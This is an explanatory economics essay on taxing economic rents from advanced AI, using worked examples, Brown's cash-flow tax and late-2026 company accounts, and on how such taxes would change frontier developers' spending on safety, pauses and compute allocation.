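# Taxing economic rents from advanced AI, and what it does to spending on safety

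## What an economic rent is, and which AI profits are rents

An economic rent is a return above the minimum needed to bring an investment or activity about. The term comes from land, which exists no matter how much a tenant pays to use it. Economists have favoured taxing rents for well over a century because the tax gives owners no reason to behave differently. A small number of companies design the chips, run the data centres and train the most capable AI models. If those models come to do a large part of the world's work, the companies may earn far more than their investors required to put money in. Economists and politicians have proposed taking a share of that surplus through taxes on robots, computing power, model output, land or profits, and through public shareholdings.

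How well any of these would work depends first on how much of the profit is rent, since a tax that takes more than the rent stops projects worth doing. It also depends on how the tax changes what managers spend on making models more capable and on making them safe.

### Rent, normal return and quasi-rent

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood split the return on capital into two parts. The normal return is the risk-adjusted return that investors require to fund a project, and rent is any return above that.

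Suppose investors require a 10% return and a project returns 15%. A tax that takes four of the five extra points leaves them 11%, so the project goes ahead. If the state takes four points from a project that returns 10%, investors are left with 6%. They put their money elsewhere, the state collects nothing, and the project's output is lost. This is the case for taxing rents heavily and normal returns lightly or not at all.

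A third kind of income, the quasi-rent, is harder to classify. It looks like rent once a company has made its investment, but investors would not have put up the money without expecting it. Once a company has paid to train an AI model, for example, it will keep selling access at any price above the cost of running the model, so nearly everything it earns looks like surplus. A government could take most of that surplus without losing the existing model, but investors might then not fund the next one. Korinek and Lockwood warn in a footnote that a government has to distinguish between returns that exceeded what investors required from the outset and returns that only repay an earlier risky investment.

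### A developer with a one-in-five chance

Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, spends $10bn this year on a new model. Of this, $6bn goes on compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. Another $1bn is safety spending, meaning money, staff and computing power used to make the system less likely to cause serious harm. The remaining $3bn covers everything else. The project has a one-in-five chance of bringing in receipts next year, and otherwise it brings in nothing. The investors are indifferent to risk and require an average return of 10%, so they need $11bn back on average.

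Two versions of the project differ only in what success pays.

| $bn | Good project | Break-even project |
|---|---|---|
| Spending this year | 10 | 10 |
| Receipts next year on success | 100 | 55 |
| Expected receipts (one-fifth of that) | 20 | 11 |
| Receipts that investors require | 11 | 11 |
| Rent | 9 | 0 |

If five developers each spend $10bn on the break-even project, on average one of them succeeds and collects $55bn. Together they have spent $50bn and earned a 10% return, so the $45bn difference between the winner's revenue and its own spending is all quasi-rent. Many outsiders will call that $45bn a windfall, because they see a company that spent $10bn and took in $55bn.

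If a government taxes profits at 50% and gives nothing to companies that fail, the break-even project keeps $32.5bn when it succeeds. With a one-in-five chance of success, that averages $6.5bn for $10bn spent, so nobody would start it. The good project keeps $55bn of its $100bn when it succeeds, which is only enough to break even. Any tax rate above 50% would stop it, despite its $9bn of rent.

Suppose the government fixes this by treating losses like profits. It lets the developer deduct the $10bn next year, when the outcome is known, and pays out half the loss if the project has failed. The break-even project makes an average profit of $1bn ($11bn less $10bn), and the state takes half of it. But that $1bn was only the normal return of 10% that investors required. They now earn 5%, so they still refuse to invest.

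### Brown's cash-flow tax

The timing is still wrong, because the developer spends its money this year and gets the deduction a year later, without interest. In 1948 the American economist E. Cary Brown described a tax that fixes both this and the unequal treatment of losses. Under this tax, called a cash-flow tax, a company pays tax on its receipts minus all its spending in the same year, including investment. When the result is negative, the state pays the company a loss refund equal to the tax rate times the loss.

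At a tax rate of 78%, which Norway charges on petroleum profits, the state would pay $7.8bn to a developer that spent $10bn this year and received nothing. Investors would provide the other $2.2bn. Next year, the state would take 78% of whatever the developer received.

If the break-even project succeeds, the investors keep 22% of $55bn, or $12.1bn. Their average return is one-fifth of that, $2.42bn, which covers their $2.2bn stake plus the 10% they require. The project still breaks even, so they are as willing to fund it as before. If the good project succeeds, they keep $22bn. Their average return is $4.4bn, which is $1.98bn more than they require. The state puts in $7.8bn and gets back $15.6bn on average, leaving it $7.02bn ahead after allowing 10% on its own money. The two gains add up to the $9bn of rent, with 78% going to the state and 22% to the investors.

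The result does not depend on these figures. A project that costs C now and is expected to bring in R next year is worth R/(1 + r) − C to investors who require a return of r. Under a cash-flow tax at rate t, it is worth (1 − t)R/(1 + r) − (1 − t)C, which is (1 − t) times the untaxed value. If t is below 100%, a positive value stays positive and a value of zero stays zero. Economists call such a tax neutral because every project worth doing before tax is still worth doing after it.

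*Government as Investor* (Morrow, 2017) describes the state under these conditions more as an investment partner than as a tax collector, because it contributes its share of the capital and takes its share of losses as well as gains. The treasury puts $7.8bn into the break-even project and receives $42.9bn if it succeeds, but four times in five the project fails and the treasury gets nothing. Averaged over all outcomes, the treasury earns only a 10% return on its contribution, so the $42.9bn does not show that the tax has captured a rent.

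Korinek and Lockwood accept the theory and name its conditions. The company must deduct investment in full at once. It must not deduct interest as well, because the immediate deduction already makes up for the wait, and deducting both would turn the tax into a subsidy. The tax must also treat gains and losses the same way, which they regard as difficult in practice. In the example, the treasury pays $7.8bn to a company that has so far earned nothing, and it will usually never get the money back. They add that a high return on an uncertain investment may be payment for bearing risk. Brown's tax allows for this, unlike a tax on only the winners' profits, because the state carries the same fraction of the risk as it takes of the gain.

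Existing company taxes fall between a tax on income and a tax on cash flow. The American one began as a tax on income, and successive reforms, most recently in 2025, have moved it partway towards cash flow. The Hamilton Project (2026), a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, calls the result a hybrid that treats different investments and different kinds of finance inconsistently, and proposes completing the move. The inconsistency can benefit companies. Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax rate on a further investment can fall below zero when a firm writes off equipment faster than it wears out and also deducts the interest on the loan that bought it.

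### Why rent matters more as labour's share falls

Governments have not needed to tax rents much because they could tax wages. About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, a leading AI developer; the company had no part in the analysis.) They imagine AI eroding that tax base in two stages. In Stage 1, machines take over more and more of the work, but people are still the consumers. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and also use a growing share of it for their own purposes, such as building more data centres.

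For Stage 1, they derive the most that a tax on wages can raise as a share of output. This ceiling is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of output and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the ceiling is half of output when capital receives a third, roughly its share today, and under a tenth of output when capital receives nine-tenths. They concede that output may grow enough in the meantime for wage taxes to raise as many dollars as before, but the pressure to find another tax base would still be strong.

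Their main replacement is a tax on consumption, followed by a tax on rents. The case for taxing rents is partly that separating them from the normal return on capital becomes more worth the effort as capital's share of output grows. The work is laborious, and while capital receives only a third of output, it affects a modest part of the economy. If capital receives nearly all output, the distinction determines what a government can safely tax.

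To show why the sorting matters, they build a model in which production uses capital K, which people can increase by saving, and a factor F, whose supply is fixed. Output is AK^γF^(1−γ), where A is productivity, so the owners of F receive a share 1 − γ of output. A tax on the normal return to K makes people save less, which eventually reduces K. A tax on the income from F leaves the amount of F unchanged and only transfers money from its owners to everyone else. If governments cannot raise consumption taxes as high as they would like, the best policy in the model is to raise the tax on F until owning more of it is no longer associated with being better off.

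Tax offices often cannot tell K from F. A further result is that when one rate has to cover both, the best rate is higher than it would be for capital alone, because part of the tax base cannot shrink. The best rate rises with the fixed factor's share of income and with how unequally people own it. So a government that cannot separate rent from normal return has grounds for taxing the mixture somewhat more than capital alone, though doing so reduces investment.

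The model assumes that F is fixed. Korinek and Lockwood's candidates for fixed factors in an AI economy are land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, deposits of rare earths and datasets that nobody can replicate, though they are wary about some of these. The known deposits of a mineral are fixed today, but exploration finds more, and a heavy tax on deposits would discourage exploration. They extend the logic to monopoly profit, subject to the footnote on quasi-rents. The algebra does not determine how large the fixed factor's share would be in practice.

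The best tax treatment of normal returns changes in Stage 2. If AI systems own the capital and reinvest what they earn, little reaches human consumers, so a tax on consumption raises little revenue. The best policy is then to tax the capital itself each year. In the simplest version of the model, the tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. Any identifiable rent could still be taxed at close to 100%.

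Tax specialists who focus on current budgets are less keen on singling out AI. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel grant that taxing a true windfall would not reduce the investment that produced it, but they doubt that the present American system could capture one or that it would raise serious revenue soon. They would rather tax all capital income more effectively. They also report a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI reduces projected federal debt in every scenario, and reduces it most where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the top. That result is hard to reconcile with predictions that the tax base will collapse. But even in that scenario, Gordon and Patel say, the tax system reaches only a fraction of capital income, and the study does not settle whether it should target rents.

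### Who earns the money in late 2026

The accounts for the autumn of 2026 show large profits from AI, but mostly not at the companies whose models the public uses.

| Latest quarter, $bn | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (chips) | 115.8 | 77.5 |
| Amazon Web Services (cloud) | 46.0 | 17.8 |
| Anthropic (frontier developer) | 17.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI (frontier developer) | 10.0 | −10.9 before share-based pay |

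The clearest candidate for rent is the profit of the chip maker NVIDIA, whose processors fill most AI data centres. It reported that its operating income in the three months to 25 October had more than doubled from $36.0bn a year earlier. It kept about two-thirds of its revenue as operating profit, after deducting research costs as they arose, much as a cash-flow tax would. Its operating expenses for the quarter, including research, came to $9.2bn. Suppose it had spent that much every quarter for ten years, which is far more than it did. The total would be $368bn, and a 10% return on it would be about $37bn a year, against operating income now running at $310bn a year. This test is rough because it omits the losses of chip companies that failed, which should count just as those of the four losers do in the example. Even so, it is hard to believe that investors needed the prospect of profits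 this large to fund the designs, and a good part of the profits is probably rent. Korinek and Lockwood treat the makers of compute separately from its owners because a tax on owning chips falls on reproducible capital, whereas a tax on a chip maker's monopoly profit need not discourage anything.

Cloud companies, which buy the chips and rent out computing power, are harder to judge. Operating income at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rose 55% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). AWS made up less than a quarter of the group's sales but well over half of the $28.1bn operating income that Amazon (2026) reported for the quarter. But operating income doesn't subtract the return investors require on the money spent on buildings and machines. Amazon expects its capital spending to reach $220bn in 2026, up from $128bn the year before, as D'Innocenzio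 (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Most of this is for data centres. At the 10% required return in the running example, one year's spending on that scale must earn $22bn a year after depreciation before any of the profit is rent. AWS earns about $71bn a year at its present pace, but part of that comes from ordinary business computing that has little to do with AI, and part from equipment bought in earlier years. Over the twelve months to September, the group paid out $42.4bn more cash than it took in. Some of the cloud profit may be rent, but much of it looks like an early return on a very large and risky investment.

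The developers are mostly losing money. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in one quarter, but its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1bn to $10.9bn, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). If the whole $10.9bn had been a cash loss (not quite all of it was), a state with a 78% cash-flow tax would have paid OpenAI about $8.5bn for the quarter.

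Anthropic is closer to profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports a net loss of $23.3bn for the same three months, but most of that was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. The operating loss was $567m. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, excludes the paper charges and share-based pay and calculates an adjusted operating income of $1.62bn on revenue of $16.3bn for the first half of the year.

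The developers' spending explains much of the pattern. By Tully's figures, Anthropic took in $11.6bn in the second quarter and spent $5.6bn of it on compute. It has since disclosed commitments to spend about $895bn, mostly on compute. The cloud companies that receive this money pass a large part of it to chip makers, since chips and other equipment account for around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Whoever controls the scarcest input can charge for it until little surplus is left for companies further down the supply chain. In late 2026 that input is chips, so a tax only on the profits of frontier developers would miss most of the surplus. This could change within a few years if chips became plentiful while good models stayed scarce.

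However, a loss today does not rule out rent. The good project also loses $10bn in its first year, even though its expected rent is $9bn. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise spend some of their money on models that have yet to earn anything.

Owners of sites and power supplies are the closest to the textbook landlord. A plot beside a high-voltage line with spare capacity rises in value when developers bid for it, though its owner has done nothing to improve it. The owner of an old power station gains in the same way when electricity prices rise. But high prices persuade investors to build new stations, so the income from those is a normal return or a quasi-rent. These gains are spread among landowners and utilities, so no single company's accounts show the total. On Tully's 80% figure, land, buildings and grid connections together make up only the remaining fifth of a data centre's cost, which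 puts some limit on these gains for now.

Finally, researchers can earn rents too. Only a few hundred people know how to train a frontier model, and competition between companies to hire them can raise their pay far above what it would take to keep them in the work. The excess is rent, even though the company books it as a cost. Part of this excess is a return on their years of training, which makes that part quasi-rent. The only pay figure at hand covers OpenAI's whole workforce. The company's share-based pay rose to $2.6bn in the third quarter, about a quarter of its revenue and on top of its adjusted loss, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Employers can deduct such pay under any tax on company profits, including Brown's, so rent that goes to researchers is subject only to ordinary income tax.

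### Revenue and share prices as evidence

Revenue is the weakest evidence of rent because it leaves out costs. Companies also measure it differently. Dina points out that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Part of the gap between $17bn and $10bn therefore comes from this difference in accounting.

A share price looks more promising, because it reflects the profits that buyers expect. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 implied a value of about $1.5tn (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total raised before the listing at $141bn. The listing and a private sale of shares alongside it raised another $119.5bn, so investors have put in about $260bn. The market values the company at over $1.2tn more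 than that, and the difference might seem to be expected rent.

Some of Anthropic's $1.5tn valuation may well be rent, but the break-even project would pass the same test. On the day its success became known, investors would value a company that had spent $10bn at about $55bn, even though there was never any rent in it. To measure the rent in Anthropic's valuation, one would have to subtract the money lost in every AI company that failed and allow for the odds, as investors saw them in 2021, that Anthropic would fail too, and nobody knows those odds.

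The share price is also a guess. Anthropic's shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An estimate of rent should not change by a third that quickly. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25tn despite far larger losses than Anthropic's.

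A buyer who pays $83 for a share has already paid the previous owner for the rent that the market expects, and can expect only a normal return. If a government later announces a tax on that rent, whoever holds the share at the time bears the tax, while the founders and early investors who sold keep the rent they received in the sale price.

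## How a tax on profits changes a developer's spending on safety

A tax on AI profits lowers the developer's share price. It also changes how much another dollar of safety spending costs the company and how much the company gets back from it, so managers may decide to spend more or less on safety. In the running example, the developer spends $1bn of its $10bn on safety, and the arithmetic treats that $1bn as a separate item, although real budgets rarely separate safety spending so clearly.

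### Telling safety work from capabilities work

Some work clearly counts as safety spending, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Much other safety work also improves the product. Customers will pay more, for example, for an AI agent that has stopped deleting their files by mistake. OpenAI is trying to build a system that does AI research under human supervision, and argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the same system could do safety research. Spending on that system is harder to classify, because it could count as either safety or product development.

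Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish how they use their compute. They would class any computing that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. In their hypothetical example, a company puts 66% of its compute into capabilities, 4% into research that adds almost nothing to capabilities, and another 4% into classifiers that detect misuse by customers. They think that with strong auditing, outsiders could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm the kind of change they have in mind, a fall in capabilities work from 66% to 20%. If the 6% refers to all compute, the error is too large for checking a safety share of 4%.

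An advantage of a tax that treats all spending alike is that the tax office doesn't have to classify each expense.

### What developers spend

The best figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The estimate comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company released in September 2026. Anthropic chose to track compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

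The 6% estimate covers one week at one company, Anthropic, which did the sorting itself. To check it, outsiders would need the category definitions and a chance to rerun Anthropic's classifier on a random sample, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026). The figure is also a share of research computing only, which leaves out the chips that serve customers.

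*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it had gone on research and the July week was typical, the safety share would have been $600m, which is a rough ceiling. The true figure must be a good deal lower, though salaries would add something. The running example's assumption that a tenth of the budget goes to safety is therefore probably generous.

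OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and the company says it will not bill customers for it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The 20% is not a share of OpenAI's total budget. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The main cost of a pause like that is delayed revenue, which no budget lists as safety spending.

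Other measures are cruder. The columnist Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looks negligible beside the money going into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, counts publications instead, though its author doubts that the count is a good guide to the companies' real priorities. A company has good commercial reasons to publish safety findings and keep capabilities findings secret, which would make the safety share look too high.

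### How the tax rates enter the decision

Suppose one more dollar of safety spending today protects b dollars of future profit, after discounting at the return that investors require. The protection might come from avoiding an accident that would drive customers away or lead a government to shut the model down. The company deducts the dollar at a tax rate n (for now), so it really pays 1 − n. It will pay tax on the protected profit at a rate f (for future), so it keeps (1 − f)b. What the company gets back for each dollar it gives up is therefore

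b × (1 − f)/(1 − n).

Without a tax, the developer's private return on a dollar of safety spending is b. The tax multiplies that return by (1 − f)/(1 − n). A developer that does the most valuable safety work first keeps spending until the return on the next dollar falls to one dollar, so a multiplier below 1 makes it stop sooner.

If the two rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the tax doesn't change the return on safety spending, whether the rate is 20% or 90%. The good project has expected receipts of $20bn. Suppose a further $100m of testing would make an accident that wipes out those receipts 0.825 percentage points less likely. That protects $165m next year, worth $150m today, so each dollar of testing returns $1.50. Under a 78% cash-flow tax, the testing costs the company $22m and protects $33m, so each dollar still returns $1.50.

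The rates differ when the company cannot use its deductions, or when the law changes between the spending and the profit. A windfall tax, an extra tax on unusually large profits, often brings both problems.

| Situation | n | f | Multiplier | Return per dollar of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% cash-flow tax throughout | 78% | 78% | 1 | $1.50 |
| Loss-making developer, no loss refund, 50% windfall tax on later profits | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | $0.75 |
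| The same, but the developer may deduct this year's loss from next year's profits | 9% | 50% | 0.55 | $0.83 |
| Profitable company, taxed at 21% now and 50% later | 21% | 50% | 0.63 | $0.95 |
| Profitable company, taxed at 78% this year only and 21% later | 78% | 21% | 3.6 | $5.39 |

In the three middle rows, the developer drops testing that was well worth doing before tax. Letting it carry the loss forward to next year helps little. The developer can use the deduction only if the model succeeds, which happens one time in five, and the loss earns no interest during the year's wait. At a 10% discount rate, a 50% deduction is therefore worth 50% × 1/5 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%.

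The last row shows the opposite case, in which a very high tax applies for a single year. This gives profitable companies a strong reason to bring deductible spending forward into that year, including spending on safety.

The same formula applies to delay. A company that holds back a finished model for more testing gives up sales this year, but it also avoids the tax on the profit from those sales, so each dollar of lost profit again costs it 1 − n dollars, where n is this year's tax rate. A developer that pays no tax because it is making losses bears the whole cost of the delay.

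The same derivation applies to capabilities spending. If a dollar of it brings in c dollars of future profit, the tax turns c into c × (1 − f)/(1 − n), so the tax doesn't change how b compares with c. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore split it the same way as before. A developer that can vary its budget would cut both kinds of spending when the multiplier falls below 1, though not necessarily by the same proportion. If spending has an elasticity of η, a multiplier of m changes it to m^η times its old level. With a multiplier of 0.5, capabilities spending with an elasticity of 1 falls by half, while safety spending with an elasticity of 0.5 falls by 29%. These elasticities are only guesses, and swapping them would swap the results. Safety spending also protects the profits that capabilities spending creates, so a cut in capabilities spending leaves less to protect.

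### Reasons that no tax reaches

Managers also spend money for reasons other than taxable profit. They may not want to hurt anyone, may care what their friends think of them, or may want to beat a rival. A good reputation that brings in customers isn't one of these reasons, because the company pays tax on the profit from the extra sales.

Suppose each dollar spent on safety brings the company b in taxable returns and u in untaxed benefits. Under a cash-flow tax at rate t, the company goes ahead if (1 − t)b + u is at least 1 − t, the after-tax cost of that dollar. Dividing by 1 − t gives b + u/(1 − t) ≥ 1. The tax therefore leaves the weight of the taxable returns unchanged but increases the weight of the untaxed benefits. At a 78% rate, u counts about 4.5 times (1/0.22) as much against cost as it would without the tax.

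Suppose a $100m safety programme would protect only $50m of profit, but the managers would give up another $15m of the company's money to satisfy their consciences. Without tax they turn it down, because it is worth only $65m to them. Under the 78% tax, the programme costs the company $22m and protects $11m of profit, so the extra $15m brings its value to $26m and makes it worth doing. But the same is true of a $100m training run that would bring in $50m, if the managers value being first at $15m. Oil-tax specialists call the general problem gold-plating. When the state pays most of the cost, a company can spend more on whatever its managers happen to want.

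A high cash-flow tax therefore favours safety only if managers care more about safety than about winning. The evidence on this at Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the responsible development of AI. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits, while an independent trust will elect most of the board. People who control a company through votes that carry no claim on profits have unusual freedom to pursue non-financial aims, which are not taxed.

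Mowshowitz, who read the same filing, thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, the core of the business plan is AI that helps build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The founders may sincerely believe in both aims, and the tax would magnify both.

Under a windfall tax without loss refunds, n is zero for a loss-making developer, so a dollar of safety spending still costs it a full dollar. Relative to that cost, conscience is no stronger a reason to spend than it was before the tax. The tax also reduces the profit that the spending protects, so the developer has less reason to spend overall, and conscience makes up a larger share of the reason that remains.

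### Safety paid for from spare cash

The formula assumes that a company can always raise money for profitable spending. A company short of cash may put off safety work anyway, because the benefits come late and few outsiders notice when it is missing. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found signs of this in American firms. Injury rates rose with debt and after cash flow fell, and dropped when more cash came in. If AI developers behave similarly, a tax on their profits could reduce safety spending even when n equals f.

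The size of the effect depends on how the developer would have spent the taxed money. When the good project succeeds, a 50% tax on its $90bn profit takes $45bn. If the developer would have spent that money in the same proportions as before, the tax removes $4.5bn of safety spending and $40.5bn of other spending. If managers cut safety first, safety spending falls by more.

A shortage of cash does not seem to limit spending on safety today, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7bn, but almost all of that was a non-cash charge. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9bn and its holdings at $131bn, both before the listing. Its commitments to buy compute are several times larger, though, so this could change quickly if sales slowed.

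The argument applies mainly to taxes that collect from developers that make a profit and pay nothing to those that lose money. Under Brown's cash-flow tax, the state supplies $7.8bn of the $10bn in the year when the developer has no income and a shortage of cash would do the most harm.

A developer may be shorter of chips than of money. If it cannot get more chips this year at any reasonable price, its safety researchers can have more computing power only when managers take it from capabilities research or from customers. A tax that reduces the value of all three uses by the same proportion does not change how managers divide the computing power.

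### Future profits as a reason for caution

Economists who study banks have long argued that a company with a profitable future behaves more carefully, because it has more to lose. Michael Keeley (1990) used this argument in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* to explain why American bank failures rose in the 1980s. Competition had reduced the value of a bank's licence to operate, and deposit insurance meant that the insurer would cover much of the loss if a gamble failed. Among large banks between 1970 and 1986, those with higher stock market values relative to their assets held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

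*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz, 2000) uses a model to show that capital requirements have two opposing effects on a bank's caution. Forcing banks to hold more capital encourages caution because the owners lose more in a failure. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers future profits and gives the owners less to protect. The paper suggests also capping the interest banks pay to depositors, to keep profits up.

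Applied to AI, the argument implies that the prospect of future rents gives a developer a reason to avoid accidents, and that taxing those rents weakens it. Suppose a developer could gain $2bn this year by skipping some tests and releasing a model early, but doing so would add ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would destroy future profits worth $30bn. The expected loss is $3bn, so the developer waits. If a 50% tax applies to the future profits but not to this year's, the expected loss falls to $1.5bn and the developer releases the model early.

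If the 78% tax applies to both years, the gain from releasing early is $0.44bn and the expected loss is $0.66bn, so the developer still waits. The bank argument is therefore another case of f exceeding n, with one complication. A tax that reduces financial gains and losses by the same proportion can still lead a company to take a risk it would otherwise refuse, if its managers value being first highly enough, because the tax doesn't reduce that pleasure. Suppose being first is worth $0.5bn to them. Before tax, the early release is worth $2.5bn against an expected loss of $3bn, so they wait. After the 78% tax, it is worth $0.94bn against $0.66bn, so they go ahead.

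Later evidence on banks is divided. Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used a nineteenth-century American rule that required new banks to have more capital in towns above a certain population. Banks in towns that were easier to enter lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail, as Keeley would have predicted. This is better evidence than Keeley's, because the population cutoff had little to do with how careful local bankers were.

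However, Natalya Martynova, Lev Ratnovski and Razvan Vlahu (2020), in *Bank Profitability, Leverage, and Risk-Taking*, showed in a model that a profitable core business lets a bank borrow more and so make risky side investments on a larger scale. AI companies are an obvious parallel, since they can raise enormous sums for new training runs because investors expect large profits.

A bank with a valuable licence is protecting something it already has, while a frontier developer is mostly pursuing profits it has yet to earn. Larger potential profits therefore give the developer a reason to hurry as well as a reason to avoid accidents, and which is stronger depends on how close its rivals are. The bank studies give a modest reason not to tax future profits more heavily than present ones, but only weak support for leaving AI rents untaxed.

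### Sharing losses with the state

The opposite worry about cash-flow taxes is that they will encourage gambling, because the state pays part of every loss. Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave explained in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944) that when the state carries part of the risk, an investor who dislikes risk bears less of it and may respond by taking on more.

The investors in the running example are indifferent to risk, so this would not affect them. More typical investors might be nervous about putting $10bn into a project that fails four times in five. Under a 78% cash-flow tax, they would put in $2.2bn of their own money, so they could fund about four and a half such projects with the same $10bn at stake. If there are enough good projects and enough chips, the tax could lead to more frontier training.

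The effect of a profits tax on a developer's spending on safety depends on how much of the tax value of a loss the developer can recover. In *Sharing Risk with the Government*, Alexander Ljungqvist, Liandong Zhang and Luo Zuo (2017) studied 113 changes in the corporate tax rates of American states, where firms can recover only part of that value. The average firm took less risk after a tax increase but did not respond to a cut. The response to increases was weaker where loss rules were more generous. Most existing taxes probably discourage risky investment because they refund losses only in part, and a full refund would remove this effect.

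A developer can take more financial risk without putting the public in more danger. Much safety research may produce nothing, and a risk-averse investor will be more willing to fund it when the state shares the cost. The danger grows only if most of the extra money goes into more powerful systems. This may well happen, because safety now gets only a small share of spending.

### Harm to outsiders

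These calculations count only what the company and its managers gain or lose. A neutral tax doesn't change private decisions, including those that are bad for everyone else. Suppose a $100m safety programme would protect $50m of the company's profits and spare other people an expected $1bn of harm. An untaxed company that cares only about money turns it down, because it would pay $100m to protect $50m. Under a 78% cash-flow tax, it would pay $22m to protect $11m, so it still turns the programme down, although the company and everyone else combined would be $950m better off with it.

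Courts can lead the company to account for some of the harm by making it pay damages. But they cannot collect more than the company owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no courts left. Managers with a conscience will account for more of the harm than the law makes them.

The amount left out could be very large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), starts from the value that American policy places on avoiding deaths, about $10m per life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. In most versions of the model, spending at least 1% of national output every year on reducing the risk from AI is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States that would be roughly $300bn a year, compared with the close to $40bn a year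 that Anthropic is spending on compute for all purposes.

These estimates depend heavily on how dangerous AI is and how much good the money would do, and both are guesses. But the gap is wide, and even a tenth of Jones's figure would be $30bn a year. A profit tax with equal rates would not narrow that gap by changing what a purely commercial developer wants to do.

### Whether slower progress is a cost

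Economists normally consider it a drawback if a tax stops investment that investors would otherwise have found worthwhile, but some people would consider it an advantage with frontier AI.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) illustrates the trade-off with a simple calculation. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of human extinction, and society can stop using it at any time. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should stop when the expected loss from extinction, 1% × v, reaches the 10% gain from growth, which happens when v is 10. Today v is about 6, and it rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods.

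The result depends heavily on how fast v rises. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, v takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time consumption has grown about 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%. If AI also lowers death rates from disease, people might reasonably accept much more danger, because AI would save lives as well as risk them.

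On these numbers, a tax that slowed AI could be a serious mistake or a great benefit. The simple version also leaves out the main reason people give for slowing down, which is to use the time to make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends Jones's model to temporary pauses and now supports pausing for some parameter values. An error in the original code hid some of those cases until it was corrected in August 2025.

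Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models. In the main calibration, shifting compute from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

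That result conflicts with most proposals for a slower pace. Dean and Larsen's example moves compute from capabilities research to customers, whose share rises to 51%. Gan's figures come from a calibrated model that limits how much service customers can lose, and they are weak evidence of how productive safety research will be. But they do show that slowing capabilities and funding safety are separate choices, and that slowing capabilities takes more to justify.

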